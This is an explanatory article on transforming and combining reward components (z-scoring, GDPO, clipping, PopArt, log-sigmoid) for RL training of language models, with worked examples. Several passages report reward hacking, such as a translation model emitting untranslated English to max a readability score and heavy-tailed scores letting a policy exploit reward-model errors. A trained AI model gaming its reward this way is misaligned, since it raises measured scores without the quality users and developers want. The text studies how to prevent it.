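# Rank, quantile and squashing transforms for putting reward components on a common scale

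## How one reward component or one extreme score takes over an update

Developers apply rank, quantile and squashing transforms to reward scores when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often use several scores at once, called reward components, such as how much people would like a response, how well it meets a checklist (a rubric), and how long it is. These components have different scales. A rubric score may run from 0 to 1, a preference score has no upper or lower limit, and a length score may run into the thousands.

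If a developer adds reward components without transforming them, the component with the widest spread can determine the update almost alone, and so can a single extreme score within one component. Transforms reduce this effect by changing the scores before the addition. Some cut off extreme scores, some compress the scale near its ends, and some keep little more than the order of the scores. Nearly all are monotone, meaning they never place a lower score above a higher one, though they may change the distance between two scores or make them equal.

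### From scores to an update

In each training step the trainer takes a set of prompts and samples several responses to each from the current model. The responses to one prompt form a group, and all the groups in the step form a batch. The trainer scores every response, combines its components into a total, and converts the total into an advantage: a signed number that sets how strongly the update should make that response more or less likely. For a prompt x with G responses y₁ to y_G, the update follows the direction

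(1/G) × Σᵢ advantageᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes response yᵢ, and ∇ log π is the change in the model's parameters that raises this probability fastest. The advantage multiplies that change. Scores affect the model only through this multiplier, so anything that distorts the advantages also distorts training.

The usual way to compute advantages for language models comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each response with the others in its own group:

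advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where rᵢ is the total score of response i. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question; later work often samples between 4 and 16. GRPO also limits how far one update may move the model and adds a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a starting model. Neither changes the advantages.

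Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe a model that attempts one maths problem eight times, with each attempt scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. They prove that for right-or-wrong scores the update points from the wrong attempts towards the right ones, and that its multiplier is the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G when k of G attempts are right. For a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.5 with four right and 0.33 with one right. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives 0.25 and 0.11 for the same groups. Dividing therefore gives lopsided groups more weight relative to evenly split ones.

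With two components, the advantages can go wrong in a way that doesn't show up with right-or-wrong marks. For example, five responses to one prompt might each get a preference score (component A) and a rubric score between 0 and 1 (component B). The last column uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by G − 1.

| Response | Component A | Component B | Sum | GRPO advantage |
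|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.08 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.05 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | +1.65 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.38 |

Response 3 has the highest total reward and the only positive advantage, so training on this group makes it more likely and the other four less likely, including response 4, which has the best rubric score. People might really prefer response 3 by that margin, or the model that produced the preference score might have made a mistake. If it did, the update rewards the mistake. Reward hacking starts when the measured reward rises in this way without an improvement in the quality it is meant to measure.

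### Spread acts as a weight

The takeover follows from a short calculation. Write the score of response i on component k as

rₖᵢ = μₖ + σₖ zₖᵢ

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the component in the group, and zₖᵢ is the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the response lies above or below the mean. With a weight wₖ on each component, the total splits into two parts:

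Σₖ wₖ rₖᵢ = Σₖ wₖ μₖ + Σₖ wₖ σₖ zₖᵢ

The first part is the same for every response in the group, so it disappears when the trainer subtracts the group mean. A component that gives every response 1,000 points therefore has no effect on the update. The remaining part is a sum of z-scores in which component k has the coefficient wₖσₖ. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when all weights are 1, each component's effective weight is its own standard deviation. In the group of five, the standard deviations are 1.52 for component A and 0.27 for component B, so A has about 5.5 times the influence of B, though the developer gave them equal weights. GRPO later divides by the standard deviation of the total, which shrinks both coefficients by the same factor and doesn't change their ratio.

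Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) express the same fact as a correlation in *MO-GRPO*. For uncorrelated components and a very large group, the correlation between a component and the GRPO advantage is the component's standard deviation divided by that of the total. They simulated two components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, for which the formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98. They also trained a small network to choose among 50 options under three scores with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two scores with smaller standard deviations slowly or not at all. The score with the largest standard deviation was also the noisiest, so a large standard deviation does not indicate importance or reliability.

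Their translation experiment used GRPO to train models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward component for accuracy and another for readability. Starting from Llama-3.2-3B, training raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered the accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. One output was a simplified English sentence with no Japanese in it, and it scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the starting model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. But with the two other starting models, the trained version won 66.0% and 53.0% of comparisons.

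Setting each weight to a fixed 1/σₖ does not reliably correct the imbalance, because the standard deviations differ from prompt to prompt and change as the model improves.

### Giving each component its own z-score

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, let the data do the correcting. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, computes z-scores for every component separately within the group and adds them afterwards:

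advantageᵢ = Σₖ wₖ (rₖᵢ − μₖ) / σₖ

A second normalisation, over the whole batch, keeps the advantages from growing with the number of components. Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed the same separate z-scores without the batch step. They prove that multiplying a component by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the resulting order of responses, so its units do not matter. Z-scoring is linear, so it keeps the relative distances between a component's scores, which makes it the natural baseline for the nonlinear transforms.

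Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference between GRPO and GDPO with two responses and two reward components, each a check scored 0 or 1. The z-scores of any two unequal scores are −0.7071 and +0.7071, because the sample standard deviation is the distance between the scores divided by √2. If the first response fails both checks and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO assigns advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071. If the second passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, and GRPO assigns the same advantages. GDPO assigns ±0.7071 in the first case, because the check that both responses fail contributes nothing, and ±1.4142 in the second.

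Their argument fails for an example they give with three responses. One component has scores (1, 1, 0) and the other has (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. They say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. Each component does get non-zero z-scores, but the second component is one minus the first, so its z-scores are those of the first with the opposite sign. With equal weights, the sum is again zero for every response.

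The training results favour GDPO, mostly by modest margins. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with a correctness component between −3 and 3 and a format component of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, against 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the format gain was 0.6 points. In mathematics, where the reward combined correctness with a length limit, GDPO scored 29.4% on the AIME competition problems and GRPO 23.1%. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so on this test GDPO shortened the responses while keeping accuracy about the same.

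Dropping the division by the standard deviation from GRPO did worse than either, and the tool-calling model's rate of correct format was 0%. This may be because, in a group whose correctness scores tie, only the format score varies, so the total reward has a small standard deviation. Dividing by it magnifies the differences in format. Without the division, those differences stay tiny compared with the differences in groups where correctness varies by several points.

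Applied to the group of five, separate z-scores change the winner.

| Response | z-score on A | z-score on B | Sum of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | +0.73 | +0.53 |
| 2 | −0.92 | 0.00 | −0.92 |
| 3 | +1.71 | −1.46 | +0.25 |
| 4 | −0.33 | +1.10 | +0.77 |
| 5 | −0.26 | −0.37 | −0.63 |

Response 4 now comes first and response 3 third, still with a positive advantage.

Z-scoring gives components equal spread, but it doesn't account for how much training each one still needs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that even when nearly every response already satisfies a component, it keeps its full influence after z-scoring as long as some responses in a group still fail it. Their method shrinks a component's weight as its average approaches the maximum, and it scored higher than GDPO on the harder correctness component in 12 of 15 benchmark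 comparisons. The section on adding transformed components covers what a weight means once the components share a scale.

### Preference scores have no fixed zero

Component A is a preference score, and such scores have a peculiarity that matters for every nonlinear transform. They come from a reward model, a model that developers train on human judgements of which of two responses is better. The training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

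P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88 that the first response is preferred, and so do scores of 103 and 101. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since the training data only compare responses to the same prompt. Bradley–Terry training therefore determines the differences between scores for the same prompt, but not their overall level.

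Adding the same constant to every score in a group does not affect GRPO or GDPO, because the shift cancels when the group mean is subtracted. It does matter if the scores first go through a nonlinear transform such as a sigmoid. A sigmoid maps scores of 0 and 2 to 0.50 and 0.88, a gap of 0.38. Adding 4 to both scores changes no preference, but the sigmoid now gives 0.982 and 0.998, a gap about 25 times smaller. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) argues that any nonlinear transform of a Bradley–Terry score is sensitive to such a shift, which the data do not determine. The paper therefore subtracts a reference reward, usually specific to the prompt, before applying the transform.

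Real reward models differ in level from prompt to prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) split the variance in scores into a part between prompts and a part among responses to the same prompt. On the HelpSteer2 validation set, the share between prompts was 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models, three of which had learned from pairwise preferences. For human ratings of the same responses, it was about zero. But the level can carry useful information. On the older HelpSteer set, where human ratings do differ between prompts, subtracting each prompt's average score on separate reference responses before keeping the top 30% of the whole pool made the kept responses less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Removing the level can therefore hurt when filtering data across prompts, whereas a group-relative update discards it anyway.

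### Group, batch or running statistics

The mean and standard deviation in a z-score can come from the group, the whole batch, or a running average over past steps.

Group statistics remove the prompt-dependent shift, and GDPO uses them for the components, but they magnify small differences. Scores of 0.500 and 0.501 get the same z-scores as 0 and 1, so a group in which a component is only noise affects the update as strongly as one in which it separates good responses from bad. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes this point for groups of two, where dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. For one task with a bonus for diverse answers, the paper calculates that the division also shifts the mix of answers at which training settles by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the predicted value.

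Dividing by σ multiplies each group's update by 1/σ. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning vehicle trajectories, argues that this distorts training when a developer has chosen the reward scales to express priorities.

Implementation details matter more in small groups. For two responses with different rewards, the z-scores are ±0.7071 if the variance is computed by dividing by G − 1, and ±1 if it is computed by dividing by G. If all rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the z-scores are undefined. Wang, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in that case, while *Decomposer* (2026), which applies GDPO to music notation, adds a small constant to the standard deviation in the denominator.

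Batch statistics are steadier because they use many more responses, and they preserve the difference between groups with wide and narrow spread. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses them for one Bradley–Terry component and two rubric components. Its best-documented model gained 69 points on a public leaderboard, but the recipe has several other parts, so the gain doesn't show whether batch statistics helped. However, differences in average score between prompts inflate the batch standard deviation. If 64% of a component's variance lies between prompts, the standard deviation within a group is only √0.36, or 0.6, of the batch standard deviation. After batch z-scoring, that component has about 0.6 times as much weight in comparisons within a group as a component whose average doesn't vary between prompts.

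A running average smooths the noise of single batches but lags behind a changing model. Bai and colleagues keep a running average of the correlations between components. They add a fraction of each new batch's estimate to the old value, and they wait five training steps before using the average.

### What one outlier does to a z-score

Separate z-scores settle the contest between components. They do much less about an extreme score inside one. Suppose G − 1 responses share the same score and one response lies a distance d above them. The group mean then lies d/G above the common score, the squared deviations add up to d²(G − 1)/G, and the sample standard deviation is d/√G. The distance d cancels:

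- z-score of the outlier: (G − 1)/√G
- z-score of every other response: −1/√G

When one of five responses scores above the rest and the rest are tied, its z-score is 1.79 and theirs are −0.45. With sixteen responses, the z-scores are 3.75 and −0.25. Neither pair changes with the size of the outlier. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) proves that the largest z-score possible in a sample of size G is (G − 1)/√G, and that with k equal outliers the limit falls to √((G − 1)(G − k)/(Gk)). With two equal outliers among five responses, the limit is 1.10.

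Z-scoring caps an outlier's score but pushes the other responses' scores closer together. Response 3 in the running example already has a z-score of 1.71 on component A, close to the limit. Raising its preference score from 3 to 300 increases the z-score only to 1.79. The other four responses, whose z-scores on A ranged from −0.92 to −0.20, now all lie between −0.453 and −0.445. Component A barely distinguishes them, so component B alone decides their order. Responses 2 and 5 swap places although their raw scores have not changed, and response 3 moves up from third to second, ahead of response 1.

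Bai and colleagues measure this concentration as the largest share of a group's total absolute advantage that belongs to one response. When one response is an outlier and the rest have equal scores, its share is exactly one half, whatever the group size, because the advantages sum to zero. They found that GDPO's z-scores often concentrated the update on one response in a training run that mixed mathematics, code, instruction following and writing.

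The same pattern can be desirable. When one attempt in sixteen solves a hard problem, its z-score is 3.75 and the fifteen failures get −0.25 each, which rightly emphasizes the success. An equally extreme learned preference score produces the same z-scores, but it may be an error of the reward model. The extreme score pushes the ordinary responses' z-scores closer together by inflating the standard deviation, so a remedy has to change that score before the trainer computes the standard deviation, or avoid using the standard deviation.

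## Clipping: cutting off extreme scores

Clipping replaces every score beyond a bound with the bound itself. For a lower bound a and an upper bound b, the formula is

clip(r, a, b) = min(max(r, a), b)

With bounds of −1 and 1, a score of 0.4 stays at 0.4, while scores of 3 and 300 both become 1. Clipping keeps the exact distances between scores inside the bounds but removes any difference between scores beyond the same bound.

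### Where the bounds come from

Developers can fix the bounds in advance or compute them from the scores, usually as the mean plus and minus a multiple of the standard deviation or as two percentiles. The 95th percentile is the value that 95% of the scores do not exceed. A one-sided rule caps high scores and leaves low ones unchanged. The table applies each rule to response 3's preference score in the running example, using its original value of 3 and a more extreme value of 300. The mean, standard deviation and percentiles come from the group's five scores, with linear interpolation for the percentiles.

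| Rule | Bounds | 3 becomes | 300 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds | −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean ± one standard deviation | μ − σ and μ + σ | 1.92 | 194 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | P₅ and P₉₅ | 2.42 | 240 |
| One-sided ceiling | upper bound of 1 only | 1 | 1 |

In a group this small, an outlier helps set the bound meant to clip it. Larger samples solve this for percentile bounds but not for bounds based on the standard deviation. Suppose one score changes to 300 in a batch of 1,000 scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 50 scores lie above the 95th percentile, so that bound moves by at most one place in the sorted list. The standard deviation rises to about 9.5, so the bound at one standard deviation above the mean rises from 1 to nearly 10.

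Batch-wide bounds also have a drawback for preference scores, because the overall level of these scores differs from prompt to prompt. A common ceiling can clip the scores of every response to one prompt and none of the scores for another.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested both a fixed ceiling and moving bounds while training Gemma2-2B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO is older than GRPO and trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. With a fixed ceiling, such as min(r, 5.0), lower ceilings reduced the reward-model score but raised the win rate, which is how often a judge model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running mean did not prevent reward hacking, as the section on sigmoids describes.

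### The bound decides which response wins

Clipping component A and adding the unchanged component B gives these totals for the group of five:

| Response | Sum, A unclipped | Sum, A in [−1, 1] | Sum, A in [−0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With bounds of ±1, response 3 still has the highest total. With bounds of ±0.5, response 1 has the highest total and response 3 falls to third place. The GRPO advantage of response 3 drops from 1.65 without clipping to 0.98 at ±1 and 0.32 at ±0.5, while that of response 1 rises from −0.08 to 0.49 and then 0.95. Response 1 overtakes response 3 when the bound falls below 0.7. Below 0.05, response 4 has the highest total, because component A then contributes almost nothing and response 4 has the best rubric score.

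A developer can't tell from the scores alone which of these bounds is right. With Bradley–Terry scores, a bound can be read as a preference probability if the developer first subtracts the score of a reference response. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability that people prefer the response to the reference, and a difference of 0.5 to 62%. Clipping at 1 therefore gives the same reward to every response whose probability of being preferred is above 73%.

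### Clipping before or after normalisation

If the trainer clips component A to [−1, 1] and then computes z-scores, response 3 gets a z-score of 1.41 whether its raw score was 3 or 300. The outlier no longer inflates the standard deviation, so the other four responses stay spread out, with z-scores from −1.41 to 0.14. Adding component B's z-scores then ranks the responses 4, 1, 3, 5, 2 from best to worst.

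Clipping after computing the z-scores leaves most of the distortion in place, because a raw score of 300 has already squeezed the other four z-scores together. Clipping to [−1, 1] lowers the z-score of response 3 to 1 but doesn't separate the others again, so response 5 stays behind response 2.

Looser bounds on z-scores may have no effect in small groups. As the previous section explained, no z-score in a group of G responses can exceed (G − 1)/√G. Clipping at ±3 therefore changes nothing in groups of 10 or fewer, and clipping at ±5 changes nothing in groups of 26 or fewer.

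### From Atari rewards to percentile scaling

The effects of clipping on training have been studied longest in video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), trained the same network design with the same learning rate on seven Atari games. Because score changes differ greatly between games, it set all positive rewards to 1 and all negative rewards to −1 during training. For whole-number rewards, this is the same as clipping to [−1, 1]. This kept the size of updates comparable across games, but the paper acknowledges that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. The highest scores in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023).

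Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, objected that clipping changes the agent's objective. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can bring 1,600 points, but the clipped reward is 1, the same as for a pellet. The agent learns to collect rewards often instead of maximizing their sum, and sometimes plays visibly differently as a result.

PopArt is a linear alternative to clipping. It subtracts a running mean from the values the network learns to predict and divides by a running standard deviation. Whenever these statistics change, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that the unnormalised predictions stay the same. Like clipping, PopArt limits outliers, because each new value updates the statistics before it is normalised. If each new value has weight β in the running averages, the normalised value cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size,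 about 100 for β = 0.0001. Replacing clipping with PopArt in DQN did not lower overall performance.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested how reward scale affects A2C, a standard algorithm, on the simple game Catch with 12 random seeds. With ordinary rewards, A2C scored 0.993 alone and 0.975 with PopArt. With rewards 1,000 times larger, it scored 0.002 alone and 0.996 with PopArt. With rewards 1,000 times smaller, both versions stayed near the level of random play, so PopArt helped only with large rewards.

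DreamerV3, a game-playing agent by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, uses percentiles without clipping. It works with returns, the sums of expected future rewards, and scales its advantages as

(return − predicted return) / max(1, S)

where S is a moving average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch. Hafner and colleagues chose percentiles because a few extreme returns would make the full range too wide and shrink everything else. They avoided the standard deviation because it is close to zero when rewards are rare, so dividing by it would magnify tiny differences. The minimum of 1 in the denominator prevents that.

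Percentile scaling and percentile clipping are easy to confuse. *HeiSD* (2026), a paper on controlling robots, gives a formula for percentile clipping, though not for rewards. The formula subtracts the minimum, divides by the distance from the minimum to the 95th percentile, and clips the result to [0, 1]. If a component has a minimum and 5th percentile of 0 and a 95th percentile of 4, this turns scores of 2, 4 and 40 into 0.5, 1 and 1. DreamerV3's scaling turns them into 0.5, 1 and 10, so the outlier doesn't shrink the other scores but keeps its full relative size.

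Game research still uses both clipping and normalisation. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains on rewards clipped to −1, 0 or 1 but reports the original game scores, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on the sign of the reward. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) normalises rewards instead.

### Why bounded scores limit reward hacking

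In language-model training, the main argument for clipping is that the reward model may be wrong about extreme scores. Information theory limits how much a model can gain from a bounded score without moving far from its starting point. The usual measure of that movement is the KL divergence, the average over the trained model's responses of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), where π₀ is the starting model. If every score lies in a range of width B, then

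average score of π − average score of π₀ ≤ B × √(KL/2)

The proof first bounds the gain by B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same set of responses. Pinsker's inequality then limits this distance to √(KL/2). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives an equivalent bound on the gain in terms of the largest absolute score.

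Sampling four responses from the starting model and keeping the best gives a KL divergence of at most ln 4 − 3/4, or 0.64 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For scores clipped to [−1, 1], B is 2 and the gain cannot exceed 1.13. The inequality gives no useful limit above 2 nats, because the gain can never exceed B anyway. Mroueh points out that most reward models produce unbounded scores, since their last layer can output any number.

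With some unbounded scores, a model can have an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the starting model as close to zero as you like. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for starting models whose scores have a finite average and a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows.

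For example, suppose the starting model exceeds a score t with probability 1/t³. A new model could behave identically except that it scores above 1,000 with probability one in a thousand instead of one in a billion. Its average score rises by about 1.5, for a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If the new model instead scores above a million with probability one in a million, its average rises by the same amount for a KL divergence of only 0.00003 nats. If the starting model's scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, scoring above 1,000 with probability one in a thousand would require a KL divergence of about 500 nats.

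If the extreme scores are errors of the reward model, the new model has a much higher reward but almost the same quality as before, and the KL penalty barely increases. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Bounding the score of each response prevents this, but bounding only the average score does not. Once the average is near its limit, lowering the KL divergence raises the objective more than improving the responses does, so the best strategy under this objective is to stay close to the starting model.

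The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A model that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average score at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, which is far too little gain for that much divergence. They also prove that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty raises quality without limit, although they doubt that real errors are independent.

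Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose changing the penalty instead of the score. They replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α, which for α above 1 penalises large increases in the probability of individual responses more heavily than KL does. They prove that this keeps the gain finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. In their test, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and made the reward-model scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping the sign. For example, an eighth power turns a score of 2 into 256 and leaves a score of 1 unchanged.

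With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose at first and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, that score usually rose and levelled off. The power transform never changes the order of the responses, so the collapse came only from the spacing of the scores. GRPO's limit on the z-score of a single response did not prevent the collapse.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that several recent large-scale training runs had no KL penalty, and that a penalty limits how far a model can follow a flawed score but does not correct the score. Without a penalty, the KL divergence can exceed 2 nats, and clipping guarantees only that the average gain stays below B.

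Bounds may also help when the reward model is still being trained. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied agents rewarded according to the probability that a classifier, trained at the same time, assigns to the correct label. The usual reward is the logarithm of this probability. If the classifier assigns 0.001 when the right value is 0.01, the logarithm is off by 2.3, but a linear reward is off by only 0.009. The paper's clipped linear reward made training faster and more stable in digit recognition, skill discovery and a robot object-counting task.

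### What clipping costs

Clipping cuts off a high score whether it comes from a rare success or a reward-model error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where a few huge gains and losses account for much of the result. If profits are clipped, the agent's reward doesn't depend on how large those gains and losses are. A lower bound creates the same problem for very bad responses, as discussed in the section on adding transformed components.

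Fixed bounds can also remove a component's effect. Adding 4 to every preference score in the running example doesn't change which responses are preferred, but all five scores then lie above 1, and clipping to [−1, 1] makes them equal. Component A then contributes nothing to the advantages, and response 4 ranks first because of its rubric score. Training doesn't favour higher preference scores until some responses score below the upper bound. Subtracting a reference reward for each prompt before clipping makes it less likely that all the scores are clipped to the same value.

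Z-scoring after clipping can also exaggerate small differences when almost every score in a group is above the bound. For example, clipping scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 0.9 at 1 leaves four scores of 1 and one of 0.9. The last response then gets a z-score of −1.79, the lowest possible in a group of five, although its clipped score is only 0.1 below the others.

Running bounds avoid some of this by following the scores, but they also rise when the model learns to exploit the reward model. If the bounds are one standard deviation either side of the running mean, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 give a ceiling of 1. If reward hacking then raises the mean to 6 and the standard deviation to 2, the ceiling becomes 8. A response with a score of 5 now gets a reward of 5 instead of 1, though neither the response nor the reward model has changed. Van Hasselt and colleagues warned about such moving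 targets in 2016, and PopArt adjusts the network's last layer to compensate for them. The adjustment protects a network that predicts rewards, but it doesn't stop a running clip from raising the reward for the same response.

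## Log-sigmoid and other concave curves: rewarding the weakest component first

A one-sided ceiling leaves scores below the bound unchanged and makes all scores above it equal. A concave curve has a similar effect but flattens gradually, so an extra point counts for more when a response scores badly than when it scores well. If a developer passes each component through such a curve before adding them, the total rises fastest when a response improves on its weakest component.

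The best-known curve of this kind is the log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transform, which Wang and colleagues at the University of Chicago and Google proposed in 2024:

u(x, y) = log sigmoid(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Here r is a Bradley–Terry score, r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and log is the natural logarithm.

### Where the formula comes from

Training with a KL penalty of weight γ looks for the model π that maximises

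average of u over the responses of π − γ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model. Define a tilted model π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(u(x, y)/γ) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Writing out the KL divergence between π and π* shows that the objective equals γ log Z(x) − γ × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes when π = π*, so the tilted model is the optimum.

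Wang and colleagues then argue that a developer would want the starting model restricted to its good responses. By Bayes' rule, that model writes y with probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × P(good | x, y). For γ = 1, the tilted model matches this one only if exp(u) is proportional to P(good), which gives u = log P(good), up to an additive constant. For other values of γ, the same u gives probabilities proportional to π₀ × P(good)^(1/γ), so a smaller γ filters more strictly.

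Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference, because Bradley–Terry scores only compare responses. The probability that a response is good is then sigmoid(r − r_ref), and its logarithm is the LSC transform. If people had instead labelled single responses as good or bad, the reward model would output the log-odds of "good", and log sigmoid(r) would be the right reward.

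Their first example compares two responses that people would prefer to the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. If the starting model writes both equally often and γ = 1, a model trained on the raw score writes the better one 10 times as often as the other, because their odds of being preferred are 999 to 1 and 99 to 1. Under LSC the ratio is 0.999/0.99, or 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference if the reference is already good, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can detect it reliably. Among poor responses, the two rewards give similar ratios. If people prefer one response to the reference 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, the ratio is 11 under the raw score and 10 under LSC.

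### The shape of the curve

With d = r − r_ref, the transform can be written as

log sigmoid(d) = min(d, 0) − log(1 + e^(−|d|))

so it never differs from a ceiling at the reference by more than log 2, or 0.69. Its slope is 1 − sigmoid(d), the probability that people would prefer the reference. The slope is 0.98 four points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.02 four points above it.

Because u cannot exceed 0, a model that starts with an average of −1.2 can gain at most 1.2 from training, however heavy the upper tail of the raw scores. The runaway gains that Kwa and colleagues described for heavy-tailed scores therefore cannot occur.

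Dividing by a standard deviation afterwards can undo the flattening. Suppose a single component gives three responses scores 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference. LSC turns these into −0.018, −0.007 and −0.002, which are almost equal. GRPO's z-scoring then stretches them back to −1.11, 0.30 and 0.82, close to the −1, 0 and 1 that the raw scores would have given. A saturated component stays small relative to the others if the trainer adds the transformed components and normalises only the total, but it regains full influence if the trainer z-scores each component separately, as GDPO does.

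### Why the sum acts as a logical AND

With several components, the developer wants responses that are good on all of them, so the reward should be the log-probability that a response is good on every component. If the judgements are independent, this probability is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

u(x, y) = Σₖ log sigmoid(rₖ(x, y) − r_ref,ₖ(x))

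Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses compared to a reference on two properties. People prefer the first response to the reference 90% of the time on both properties, and the second 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. The odds multiply to 81 in both cases (9 × 9, and 0.818 × 99), so the two responses have the same sum of raw scores. Under LSC the products of probabilities are 0.81 and 0.4455, and the trained model favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8. For the lopsided response, the slope of the total is 0.55 in the weak property's raw score and 0.01 in the strong one's, so nearly all the available gain comes from improving the weak property.

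The independence assumption is that, for a fixed prompt and response, the judgement on helpfulness doesn't change the probability of the judgement on harmlessness. The two can still be correlated across responses. The assumption can't be tested with separate reward models, because they give only the separate probabilities. It hardly matters in the example, since under any dependence the balanced response is good on both properties with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, the lopsided one with a probability between 0.44 and 0.45, and the ratio stays between 1.8 and 2.0. It matters more for middling responses. If both probabilities are 0.5, the true joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Two components that measure nearly the same quality would have a joint probability near 0.5, but the sum implies 0.25 and so penalises one weakness twice.

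Rubric criteria often depend on one another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of credit for using evidence, which should shrink when the facts are wrong. Its method lowers the probability that a criterion is met when a criterion it depends on probably fails. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method averaged 72.6 over three benchmarks, against 66.4 for a plain weighted sum.

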